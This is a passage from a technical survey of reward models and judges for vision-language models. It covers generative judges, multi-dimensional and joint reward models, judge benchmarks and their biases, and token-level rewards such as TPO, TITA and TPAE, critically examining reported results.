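PROVE evaluates whole captions, so it isn't a direct replacement for TLDR. But each of its edits replaces one known phrase, so a program could turn the edits into token labels, as Fu and colleagues did with theirs. Unlike their editor, PROVE's uses the image. It is unclear whether these labels would help with real hallucinations, because PROVE's main benchmarks also consist largely of deliberately altered captions.

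## Judges that give their preference as a predicted token

Unlike TLDR, a generative judge keeps the layer that predicts the next token. Its preference between two answers is the probability it gives to "A" or "B". Because the verdict is ordinary text, developers can train the judge like any other language model and have it generate reasons before its verdict.

With the same data and base model, a judge that predicts a letter is about as accurate as a scorer that outputs a number. The best generative judges are more accurate because they were also trained to reason, sometimes mostly on text-only preferences. Judgements about anything finer than the whole answer have to come from the written reasons or from separate scores for each quality.

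### The loss and the order of the answers

Let $y_1$ be the answer that the judge sees first, $y_2$ the one it sees second, $q$ the instruction to judge, and $\ell$ the letter of the answer that people preferred. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, give the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gen}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\phi(\ell \mid q, x, v, y_1, y_2)\big]$$

This is the usual next-token loss, applied to a single token. If we ignore every token except the two letters, the probability of "A" is $\sigma(z_A - z_B)$, where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the network's raw scores for the letters. The Bradley-Terry probability has almost the same form, $\sigma(r(x,v,y_1) - r(x,v,y_2))$, but each answer is scored separately. Swapping the answers only flips the sign of the difference, so an answer's chance of winning doesn't depend on its position.

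In a generative judge, $z_A$ and $z_B$ each depend on both answers and on their order. This lets the judge compare the answers directly. For example, if they disagree about the colour of a cup, it can check the cup in the image. But the loss doesn't force the judge to prefer the same answer when the order is swapped. The judge can also prefer one caption to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Such cycles are impossible when each caption gets a separate numerical score.

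Suppose a judge gives a caption a 0.7 probability of being the better one when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, a slight preference for the caption. On the log-odds scale, the two probabilities are 0.85 and −0.41. Their midpoint, 0.22, is the effect of the captions' content, and the distance from the midpoint to either value, 0.63, is the effect of position, which is almost three times as large. Someone who recorded only the judge's predicted letters would see whichever caption came first win both times.

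Developers can randomise the order of the answers during training, or instruct the judge to ignore it. A judging prompt in *Omni-Reward* (2025) says that the order is random and must not influence the judge's answer. Averaging over both orders is more reliable, but it doubles the number of calls to the judge, which is already high when answers are compared in pairs. A small GRPO group of eight answers has 28 pairs and so needs 56 calls, while a scorer needs eight.

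### Early versions: Generative Verifiers and LLaVA-Critic

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, applied the idea to text alone. They fine-tuned a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about a solution to a problem, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The model scores one solution at a time, so there is no order of solutions to swap.

In the stronger version, the model writes a step-by-step check before it answers. Different checks can lead to different verdicts, so the score is an average over $K$ of them, usually 32:

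$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\phi(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_k)$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th check. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, and the solution charges $10 for both together. An ordinary verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative one worked through the steps, found the mistake and gave it 0.0015.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the verifier to choose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Good checks to train the verifier on were hard to get. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues first had a model write checks and kept those with the right verdict, but many were still poor because a guess is right half the time. Showing the model a correct reference solution improved the checks.

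*LLaVA-Critic* (2024) trained open vision-language models as judges of answers about images. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on pairs without ties from 55.0% to 68.9%, averaged over 14 datasets. The 72-billion-parameter model, which evidently had most of this ability already, improved only from 70.1% to 71.5%.

### Learning to reason before the verdict: MSRL

More recent judges learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The judge writes an analysis and then the letter of the response it prefers. It earns 1 point if the output has the required format and 1 point if the letter matches the human label, and GRPO trains it to increase this reward. The method works without example analyses but needs many labelled pairs, and pairs with images are scarce. MSRL (multi-stage reinforcement learning), which Wang, Huo and colleagues published in March 2026, addresses this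 shortage by doing most of the training on text.

The first stage trains the judge only on text. The judge learns the format from 40,000 preferences with written reasons, and is then trained with reinforcement learning on 400,000 preferences with labels only. The image encoder and the connector stay frozen.

The second stage uses 20,000 preferences about images and videos, with each image or video replaced by a GPT-5 caption. The judge also receives 0.2 points for naming the kind of task correctly, and training includes some of the earlier text examples again so that it doesn't forget them. In the distillation step that follows, the caption-trained judge writes several analyses of the same pair. The procedure discards those that disagree with the majority verdict or break the format, and keeps the remaining one with the highest confidence. The judge then learns to produce the caption and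 that analysis from the image itself.

In the third stage, it trains with reinforcement learning on 20,000 preferences, using the real images and videos, and writes its own caption before each analysis.

Wang, Huo and colleagues also trained an ordinary scorer and a plain generative judge from the same base models, InternVL3.5 4B and 8B. The table gives the accuracy of each on two sets of answer pairs with known preferences:

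| Training | VL-RewardBench, 4B | VL-RewardBench, 8B | Multimodal RewardBench, 4B | Multimodal RewardBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 61.2% | 64.3% | 71.2% | 74.9% |
| Generative judge | 60.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% | 76.2% |
| MSRL | 69.7% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 80.5% |
| MSRL, vote of 16 samples | 71.1% | 77.5% | 74.9% | 81.3% |

The first two rows test the format most directly, because both models learned from the same image preferences. The scorer is slightly better at 4B, and the generative judge is slightly better at 8B.

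MSRL's lead is much larger, and most of it comes from the text stage. Without that stage, the 8B judge drops from 75.9% to 68.8% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 74.3% without the caption training, 73.4% without distillation and 72.6% without the final stage. The drop to 68.8% slightly overstates the effect of the text preferences, because removing the text stage also removes its format training. But the scorer wasn't trained on the 400,000 text preferences, and it could have been, since scorers can also learn from text without images. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning made the text useful.

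It is also unclear what the judge learned from the text. A judge can't learn from text alone to see that a cup is blue, so one would expect the gains to be mostly in helpfulness and logic. The 8B results fit this expectation, with MSRL gaining 18.2 points over the plain generative judge on general questions and only 3.7 on hallucination. At 4B, however, it gained 5.8 points on general questions and 15.1 on hallucination.

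Training the judge with GRPO has its own credit assignment problem. If the judge misreads the image but still picks the right letter, GRPO makes the misreading more likely too. The judge has only two letters to choose from, so this must happen often.

### Adding detail: critiques and separate dimensions

A written critique can be as detailed as a human annotator's. It might point out that one caption gets the cup's colour wrong and that the other mentions a fork that isn't in the image. But this detail is lost if only the letter is used to train the policy. To use a critique as feedback on individual tokens, a program has to identify which words it refers to, which is possible if the judge quotes them, as the reward model Perceval does.

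*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VL-MDR (vision-language multi-dimensional reward), which instead splits the verdict by type of quality. Its 21 dimensions, in seven groups, include object location, object counting, attributes of a single object, common-sense reasoning, geometry and privacy. VL-MDR produces scores and no text, so it isn't a generative judge, but it is meant to give the same kind of explanation.

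From the prompt and the image, one part of the network picks the three most relevant dimensions, and another gives them weights. A third part scores the answer on each dimension. The reward is

$$R(x, v, y) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the score on dimension $k$ and $\alpha_k$ its weight. The weights of the three chosen dimensions add up to 1, and the other 18 get zero. For "How many dogs are there?", counting should get most of the weight.

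The training data came from seven existing preference datasets with about 414,000 pairs. Three large open models named the relevant dimensions of each pair and judged the two answers on them. Chen, Huang and colleagues kept the 321,000 pairs where all three models agreed with the original label. This filter removes noise, but it probably also removes many hard pairs that were labelled correctly but misjudged by the models.

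Their ablation tests the value of finer judgement directly, with 200,000 training pairs for each version:

| Version | VL-RewardBench, average of categories |
|---|---|
| One score | 60.9% |
| 7 labelled dimensions | 64.2% |
| 21 dimensions without labels of their own | 65.9% |
| 21 labelled dimensions, all used | 68.5% |
| 21 labelled dimensions, three chosen per prompt | 70.0% |

Finer labels improve results, with 21 labelled dimensions outperforming seven. But 5.1 points of the total 9.1-point gain already appear with 21 outputs that have no labels of their own, so much of the apparent effect of detailed supervision comes from the network's structure.

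The advantage mostly disappears once the reward is used for training. When Chen, Huang and colleagues built DPO pairs with VL-MDR and with Skywork-VL-Reward, a scorer with a single output, the resulting models both scored 101.9 on LLaVA-Bench and 4.2 on MMHal-Bench, and differed by 0.1 on WildVision, which tests answers to everyday requests. DPO uses only the better and the worse answer, so VL-MDR's 21 scores become a single comparison before training begins. The dimension scores also don't locate errors. A low counting score means that some number is wrong, but a long caption may contain several numbers.

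### The case for judges that write nothing

Writing an analysis makes a judge slower. On one graphics processor, VL-MDR completed VL-RewardBench in 0.22 hours. UnifiedReward-Think, a generative judge that reasons first, took 0.52 hours and reached the same accuracy of 71.8%. The extra time accumulates during reinforcement learning, which calls the judge many thousands of times.

**YOJO.** Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once* (YOJO for short), put all the candidate answers into a single input, one after another. The model reads the input once and turns its internal vector at the end of each answer into a score. For $N$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the loss is

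$$-\log \frac{\exp(r_{\text{best}})}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(r_i)}$$

With two answers, this has the form of the Bradley-Terry loss. The image goes through the network once instead of once per answer. For images, scoring four answers together took about half as long as scoring them separately, and for video, where the visual input is much longer, it took about a quarter as long.

The 4-billion-parameter YOJO model averaged 71.2% over four image and two video benchmarks, the best average of any open model in the comparison. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model eight times the size, scored 66.9% as a generative judge. R1-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter judge that reasons before judging, scored 66.5%, and GPT-5 scored 69.5%.

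YOJO isn't ahead on every benchmark. R1-Reward beats it on Multimodal RewardBench by 82.2% to 73.2%. On a new test in which judges pick the best of four answers about an image, GPT-5 was right 87.1% of the time and YOJO 62.5%. YOJO's strongest result relative to its rivals, 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, looks unusual. A version trained on 73,000 examples instead of 436,000 got only 62.1% there. The extra data added no more than 10 points on any other benchmark, and the score on Multimodal RewardBench fell slightly. Perhaps some of the added data happens to resemble VL-RewardBench.

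The evidence from reinforcement learning is more useful, since reward models are meant for that kind of training. Yang, Ma and colleagues trained the same policy with GRPO, using either YOJO or a scorer that sees one answer at a time. The policy's win rate on WildVision rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with YOJO and to 55.8% with the other scorer. Seeing the answers together evidently helped. A model doesn't have to be a generative judge to do that, although the experiment doesn't show how well one would have done.

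YOJO gives up Bradley-Terry's protection against order effects. The model reads from left to right, so each answer's score can depend on the answers before it but not on those after it. Randomizing the order of answers during training discourages a preference for one position but can't rule it out. Yang, Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that YOJO can't explain its scores.

**Joint Reward Modeling.** Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, keep the written analysis in training and drop it afterwards. One network has two outputs: a score, trained on preferences, and a text, trained on explanations by GPT-5. The total loss is

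$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.7$, so the explanations carry most of the weight. In use, the model only computes the score.

The task was to judge edited images rather than text answers, so the results may not apply to captions. On EditReward-Bench, accuracy rose from 79.2% with preferences alone to 85.1% with explanations. The most convincing evidence is a control in which Yang, Long and colleagues paired each explanation with the wrong example. Accuracy fell to 68.3%, well below training without any text. Plain captions gave 82.3%. The model therefore learned something from the content of the explanations for each image, and could use it later without generating text.

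A general model needs only a prompt to act as a generative judge, and it can also gain from comparing the answers. On the image-editing part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Yang, Long and colleagues report 69.3% for their model and 61.9% for GPT-5, but they had GPT-5 score each edited image separately. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, showed GPT-5 both images at once and measured 73.8% on the same task, which is higher than the new model's score. Some of the gap between GPT-5's two results is probably due to ties, which are common when a model gives round-number scores.

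More computation when judging also helps slightly. Voting over 16 analyses improved MSRL by 0.8 to 1.6 points. The remaining advantage is that people can read the judge's reasons and notice when it is wrong. This helps a developer check why a policy has started to behave oddly, though the analysis may not be what produced the letter.

### Benchmarks for judges

VL-RewardBench has pairs of answers in three categories: general questions, hallucination and reasoning. *BaseReward* (2025) explains that papers report either the overall share of correct choices or the average of the category scores, which stops the largest category from dominating. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) cover six areas, including safety and knowledge, with the 5,211 pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench*. The best judges they tested in early 2025 were right 72% of the time.

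Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making images from text, editing images, writing text with images in it, and reasoning about images. For the first three tasks, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues had nine models judge every candidate pair, threw out the pairs that were easy for nearly all the models, and then kept those on which human experts largely agreed. Each judge judges every pair in both orders, and both verdicts count, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%.

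| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.4% | 91.1% | 74–80%, depending on task |
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 64.6% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.1% | 79.0% | 64.6% |
| MSRL, 8B | 75.9% | 80.5% | – |
| VL-MDR, 7B | 71.8% | 69.0% | – |
| YOJO, 4B | 82.2% | 73.2% | – |

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks come from Wang, Huo and colleagues, and those for the other general models from Yang, Ma and colleagues. Humans reach more than 90% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. All the general models in the table date from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the judges that leading labs use now.

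Comparisons between papers are unreliable. On VL-RewardBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 66.7% in the YOJO paper and 36.9% in the VL-MDR paper, presumably because the prompts and test procedures differ. That difference is three times as large as the gain from MSRL. Some entries also can't be right. The MSRL paper gives Gemini 1.5 Pro an average of 63.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, although its lowest category score is 63.9%. Comparisons within one paper, such as MSRL against its own baselines, are more reliable.

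Benchmark scores probably overstate how useful a judge is for training. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that judges agreed with people up to 12 points less often when both answers came from the same model, as they do in GRPO. Judges on the reasoning task also favoured answers that contained images. They were 28 to 49 points more accurate when people preferred the answer with an image than when people preferred the text-only one. A policy could quickly learn to exploit this bias. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that a good benchmark score can hide such shortcuts, including a preference for a certain answer length.

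### Do the judges look at the image?

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges without the image. Their accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell by only 2 to 4 points. GPT-4o, for example, went from 61.1% to 57.9%. On a second benchmark, two of the six did slightly better without the image.

The judges mostly based their preferences on how informative an answer was, meaning how much it offered beyond a minimal reply. In one example, a user asks for the name of the park in a photograph, but the name isn't visible. One answer says so, and the other makes up a name and claims that it is written on a bench. The judge prefers the second answer, although the same model, when asked directly, replies that the image doesn't show a name.

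To measure this, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. As a judge, GPT-4o was 59 points more accurate on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer than on pairs where they didn't. Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explains only part of the gap, which was still about 45 points when both answers were the same length. People preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the benchmark's pairs. When the researchers balanced the two groups, accuracy fell from above 65% to around 55%.

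This matters a great deal for hallucination because invented details make an answer look more informative. It may explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 21.8% on the hallucination category in the VL-MDR paper, far worse than guessing.

Training can produce the same behavior. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes multimodal reward models that learn text-only shortcuts, which work on data similar to the training set but fail on other data.

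BIRCH, the remedy from Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, has the judge first correct both answers against the image and merge them into one accurate and detailed reference. The judge then compares each answer with this reference. BIRCH reduced the bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%, without training. In effect, the judge checks individual claims before giving an overall verdict, much as RLAIF-V does with its yes-or-no questions.

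A small drop in accuracy without the image doesn't prove that a judge ignores it. If the correct answer in most pairs is also the better written one, even a judge that uses the image will lose little accuracy without it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, raise this point and then examine a stricter test. For example, if a text calls a cup red but the photograph shows a blue one, editing the photograph to make the cup red makes the text true, so a judge that uses the image should change its verdict. The grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after such edits, minus the share that change when the image is resaved without edits.

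They show that this test is also flawed, because a judge that uses the image but misses the edit gets the same low score as one that ignores the image. They therefore add a second test, which checks whether the judge, given the original image, rates the correct text above the text with the mistake. A judge that can't see the image should succeed at most half the time. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision had a grounding score of 0 but found the mistake every time, so it was clearly using the image.

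Results vary widely across the nine judges. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest, had an average grounding score of 0.70 and found 87% of the mistakes. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and found 65%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.20 and found 50%. A result of 50% on the second test does not show that the judge looked at the image at all. The test sets are small, and the mistakes are artificial, like those in TLDR's training data.

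### Teaching the answering model to judge: PrefMind

In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (October 2026), Zou, Hong and colleagues asked whether a model gives better answers if it learns to judge them itself. Their method, PrefMind, starts with two copies of the same Qwen3-VL model. One is the generator, which will become the finished model, and the other is its critic.

The critic and the generator both see a pair of answers, but not the label recording which one people preferred. The critic writes a critique and picks the letter of the better answer. The generator reads the critique, but not the letter, and writes its own critique and choice. The critic can then revise. If the generator's choice and the critic's final choice both match the label, the generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer. The critic compares the new version with the old one, in random order, and its choice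 sets the generator's reward for writing.

Each judgement earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, with adjustments when the discussion changes the critic's first choice from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Every pair appears in both orders, and a judgement earns an extra point only if the model is right both times. A model that is right in both orders averages two points, while one that always picks the first answer is right once and wrong once, so it averages zero. The reward therefore favours consistency across orders, which the basic loss does not.

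Training used about 39,000 pairs, most about helpfulness and the rest about safety. The generator's average score on eight measures of answer quality rose by 2.4 points at 2 and 4 billion parameters and by 3.5 at 8 billion. The two larger versions beat DPO, PPO and GRPO trained on the same data, but the smallest did worse than DPO and GRPO. The averages depend heavily on a few tests. At 8 billion parameters, almost half of the gain comes from a 13.5-point rise on a single safety benchmark. None of the eight is a dedicated test of hallucination.

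The generator also became a better judge, by 3 to 8 points. But better judging did not consistently go with better answering. At the two larger sizes, an ordinary scorer judged more accurately than the critic. At 4 billion parameters, the PPO and GRPO models judged more accurately than PrefMind's generator but improved less at answering. Giving judging more weight in the generator's training made it a better judge but improved its answers less. Zou, Hong and colleagues suggest that understanding the reasons for a preference matters more than ranking answers correctly. The generator may equally benefit from practice in improving good answers, whatever it understands about them.

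The discussion has a drawback as well as benefits, because the critic became less accurate after reading the generator's critique. Using separate models for the generator and critic seems to help, since answer quality improved by 2.4 points, compared with 0.4 points when one model played both roles.

PrefMind also leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved, because every token of a critique or an answer still gets the same advantage.

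## Rewards taken from next-token probabilities: TPO, TITA and TPAE

Next-token probabilities can also provide feedback on single tokens without a judge. TPO compares a token's score given a clear image with its score given a noisy one. TITA uses a small model to adjust each token that a larger model is about to generate. TPAE compares the tokens in an answer with the same tokens in correct answers.

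All three improved on their baselines, though it isn't clear that the new signals produced all of the gains. TPO and TPAE also rely on how strongly a word depends on the image. This dependence seems to be a good guide to which words to focus on in training, but it can't show whether a word is right, because a model can confidently misread an image.

### The reward inside a DPO-trained model

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same loss can also be derived by treating each token as a choice with its own reward.

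Let $h_t$ stand for the image, the prompt and the tokens before token $t$, and let $r_t$ be the reward for token $t$. $V(h_t)$ is the reward that the ideal policy $\pi^*$ can expect from that point on, after subtracting the KL penalty. This policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)} = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

The ideal policy therefore makes a token more likely than the reference model does if the token earns a reward itself or improves the prospects for the rest of the answer. When we sum this equation over an answer's tokens, every $V$ cancels except the one at the start. That term is the same for both answers in a preference pair, so it cancels as in the original derivation and leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

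Suppose a judge scores a caption only once it is finished, and deducts one point if it contains "fork". At one position, the reference model is equally likely to write "fork" or "chopsticks", and "fork" can't appear anywhere else. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy writes "fork" 27% of the time. The log-ratio is −0.62 for "fork", 0.38 for "chopsticks" and zero for every other word in the caption, because no other word affects the score. The log-ratio therefore penalizes the word that lowered the score, even though the judge scored the whole caption.

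A trained model may be far from this ideal. Preferences between answers don't fully determine the rewards of tokens, because adding $\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$ to each reward, for any function $\Phi$, leaves the ideal policy and the preferences unchanged. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also note that the training data determines how close the learned values come to the true ones. If every rejected caption contains both "fork" and "gleaming", DPO can assign a low reward to either word.

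A negative log-ratio doesn't indicate an error either. The average log-ratio, weighted by the reference model's token probabilities, is negative whenever the two models' probabilities differ. In the example above, it is −0.12.

The evidence that DPO identifies the right words in practice is a few text examples. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at these two errors.

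They also searched for summaries with a high total reward by keeping several partial summaries at each step. Keeping five raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the hidden reward becomes unreliable when the search optimises it too strongly.

### Comparing a clear image with a noisy one: TPO

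The DPO log-ratio doesn't separate the influence of the image from that of the text. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, measure the image's influence directly. They add noise to the image $v$ to get a corrupted version $\tilde v$, and compute

$$d_t = z(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t}) - z(y_t \mid x, \tilde v, y_{<t})$$

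where $z$ is the model's raw score for the token, before the scores become probabilities. A large $d_t$ means that the token depends on details that the noise hides. A sigmoid turns the difference into a number between 0.5 and 1.5:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(d_t) & \text{in the preferred answer} \\ 1.5 - \sigma(d_t) & \text{in the rejected answer} \end{cases}$$

TPO (token preference optimization) then replaces each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss with

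$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})} + \log \frac{c_t^{\theta}}{c_t^{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $c_t^\theta$ comes from the policy and $c_t^{\mathrm{ref}}$ from the reference model. Gu and colleagues describe $c_t$ as multiplying the token's probability, but inside the logarithm this becomes a separate bonus. It doesn't give image-dependent words more weight in the original DPO term.

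In an invented example, the preferred answer contains "the blue cup". The raw score of "blue" is 9 with the clear image and 7 with the noisy one, so $d_t = 2$ and $c_t = 1.38$. The score of "the" is 12 with both images, so $d_t = 0$ and $c_t = 1$. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both bonuses are zero. If training raises $d_t$ for "blue" from 2 to 4, the bonus is 0.07. If it raises $d_t$ for "the" from 0 to 2, the bonus is 0.32. The loss therefore gives a larger bonus for making "the" depend on the image than for making "blue" depend on it more.

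In the rejected answer, $c_t$ falls as $d_t$ rises, and a lower total reduces the loss. Training therefore makes the words in that answer more dependent on the image too, even the wrong ones. If "red" is wrong, for example, the policy can do this by lowering the word's score for the noisy image, without making the word more likely.

The measurements fit this reading. In reference answers to MMHal-Bench questions, the average $d_t$ rose during training from 1.83 to 5.72 for nouns and adjectives and from 0.90 to 4.87 for other words, which is almost the same increase for both groups. A model can also raise all its raw scores for the clear image by the same amount, which increases $d_t$ for every word without changing any probability. The nearly equal increases don't prove that this happened, but subtracting log-probabilities instead of raw scores would have ruled out this cause.

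Gu and colleagues trained on 5,000 RLHF-V pairs but ignored the marks that show which phrases people had corrected. The table includes two controls. One adds no noise, so the two images differ only by small losses from converting file formats. The other reverses the rewards. HallusionBench consists of questions about images, including images that people have edited so that general knowledge gives the wrong answer.

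| Training of LLaVA-1.5 7B | AMBER questions, F1 | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | HallusionBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 61.5% | 47.2% |
| DPO | 82.1 | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| TPO without noise | 82.6 | 58.3% | 49.4% |
| TPO with reversed rewards | 80.7 | 64.6% | 48.6% |
| TPO | 85.0 | 51.0% | 50.2% |

On AMBER and MMHal-Bench, TPO loses most or all of its lead over DPO when run without noise, and it does worse than DPO when its rewards are reversed. This is good evidence that the intended signal matters on these two benchmarks, although the lead on MMHal-Bench is only seven of 96 answers. On HallusionBench, TPO keeps most of its lead without noise and even with reversed rewards, so something other than the intended signal must produce most of that lead.

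With Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model, TPO reduced the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 29.0% to 18.8%, while DPO reduced it to 28.1%. TPO didn't change the AMBER score. The second pass with the noisy image lengthens training by about 40%, from 1 hour 24 minutes to 1 hour 57 minutes for LLaVA.

### Steering a frozen model: TITA

TPO trains the model that answers. TITA, introduced in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), leaves that model unchanged and trains a much smaller one, TinyLLaVA with 1.5 billion parameters, to steer it.

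The preference pairs need no human labels. The large model first answers a question about the original image, and this becomes the rejected answer. It then answers the same question about several altered copies of the image, for example cropped, noisy or with stronger contrast, and merges these answers into the preferred one. In one example, the merged answer mentions a red traffic light and a billboard that the original answer left out.

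No step checks whether the merged answer is true, so it may also collect mistakes from several copies. GPT-4o preferred the merged answer in 97.3% of cases on one dataset and 85.1% on another. But Zou, Sridhar and colleagues found that GPT-4o as a judge strongly favours the more informative answer, even without seeing the image, and merged answers are likely to benefit from that bias.

The small model learns to give the preferred answers a higher probability than the rejected ones, through a DPO-style loss without a reference model. While the large model $\pi_\theta$ writes, the small model $\pi_r$ adjusts the probability of each possible next token:

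$$\pi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})\; \pi_r(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})^{\lambda}$$

The procedure then picks the most likely token. With $\lambda = 0$, the small model has no influence. In tests, $\lambda = 0.6$ worked best. Suppose the large model gives "fork" 50% and "chopsticks" 40%, while the small one gives them 20% and 60%. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the products are 0.19 for "fork" and 0.29 for "chopsticks", so the procedure picks "chopsticks".

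This formula contains no ratio, although Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe the signal as a log-probability ratio. A related technique that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues discuss divides the small model's probability by its probability before preference training, which isolates the effect of that training. Without the division, the result also includes the language habits the small model already had. If TinyLLaVA already gave "chopsticks" the higher probability before preference training, the preference pairs contributed nothing in this example. A run using TinyLLaVA without preference training would show how much of the gain comes from combining two models, but the ablations vary only $\lambda$ and the way the pairs are made.

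The reported gains are large, and the method adds little time per answer. Critic-V, the comparison method, has a separate model criticise whole answers:

| Model | CHAIR-S | POPE | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.1% | 91.3 | 1.2 |
| With Critic-V | 18.1% | 95.9 | 7.9 |
| With TITA | 10.5% | 96.1 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, 27.5B | 41.3% | 88.8 | 3.9 |
| With Critic-V | 16.7% | 94.1 | 23.5 |
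| With TITA | 12.5% | 94.7 | 4.2 |

With TITA, LLaVA-1.5 7B's CHAIR-S fell from 48.8% to 20.3%, and its score on MMVet, a test of general visual skills, rose from 30.5 to 39.1. Training the small model took 0.4 hours. MARINE, another method that changes only the decoding, had a lower CHAIR-S (17.8%) but a higher share of wrong objects (7.2%, against 5.6% for TITA).

As with FiSAO, the CHAIR scores come without a measure of coverage. The POPE scores are also suspiciously high. Given the wrong labels that Neuhaus and Hein found, even a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 95.

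### Comparing tokens with those in correct answers: TPAE

TPAE (token-level perception-grounded advantage estimation) uses image dependence in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) applies it to problems with a known final answer, such as geometry questions. Perceval also changes the advantage of individual tokens, but it needs a trained judge to find them, whereas TPAE uses only the policy's own probabilities.

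TPAE computes the image dependence and prediction entropy of every token in an answer. Image dependence is the KL divergence between the policy's next-token probabilities with the full image and with 60% of its patches hidden. Entropy is low when the policy puts most of its probability on one token and high when it spreads probability across several.

The policy writes 16 answers to each problem. TPAE takes the correct ones and, for each distinct token in them, fits a two-dimensional bell curve to its pairs of dependence and entropy. For any occurrence of the same token, it then measures the distance $M$ from the centre of the curve, in units that allow for the curve's spread. A token with $M$ above 3.03, which should happen only 1% of the time by chance, gets a penalty:

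$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A} + \sigma\big(\min(0,\ 3.03 - M)\big) - 0.5$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the answer's usual GRPO advantage. At $M = 5$ the penalty is 0.38, so an advantage of 1 becomes 0.62 and an advantage of −1 becomes −1.38. The penalty never exceeds 0.5, and other tokens keep the original advantage.

TPAE also doesn't penalize tokens that don't appear in any correct answer. If the policy misreads a length as 17 and no correct answer contains that number, TPAE doesn't penalize the 17, even though it is the most obvious mistake.

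The idea came from 12,800 answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 100 problems. In correct answers, the model was more confident about tokens that depended more on the image, but in wrong answers it stayed uncertain even when the dependence was strong. Zhang and Liao call the second pattern "non-resolving grounding", meaning that the image affects the prediction but doesn't resolve the model's uncertainty.

They also found that 7.64% of the tokens in wrong answers lay more than three units from the centre. Annotators examined 200 of these and attributed 68.5% to misreading the image, 18.8% to faulty reasoning and only 3.7% to harmless variation. This suggests that the outliers often mark errors. Rating ordinary tokens from the same answers would strengthen the evidence, because some of those tokens must be errors too.

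TPAE raised the average accuracy on seven benchmarks in all four comparisons. The experiments also used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping and sampling:

| Model and algorithm | Without TPAE | With TPAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 43.9% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 45.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | 58.3% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, DAPO | 58.9% | 61.4% |

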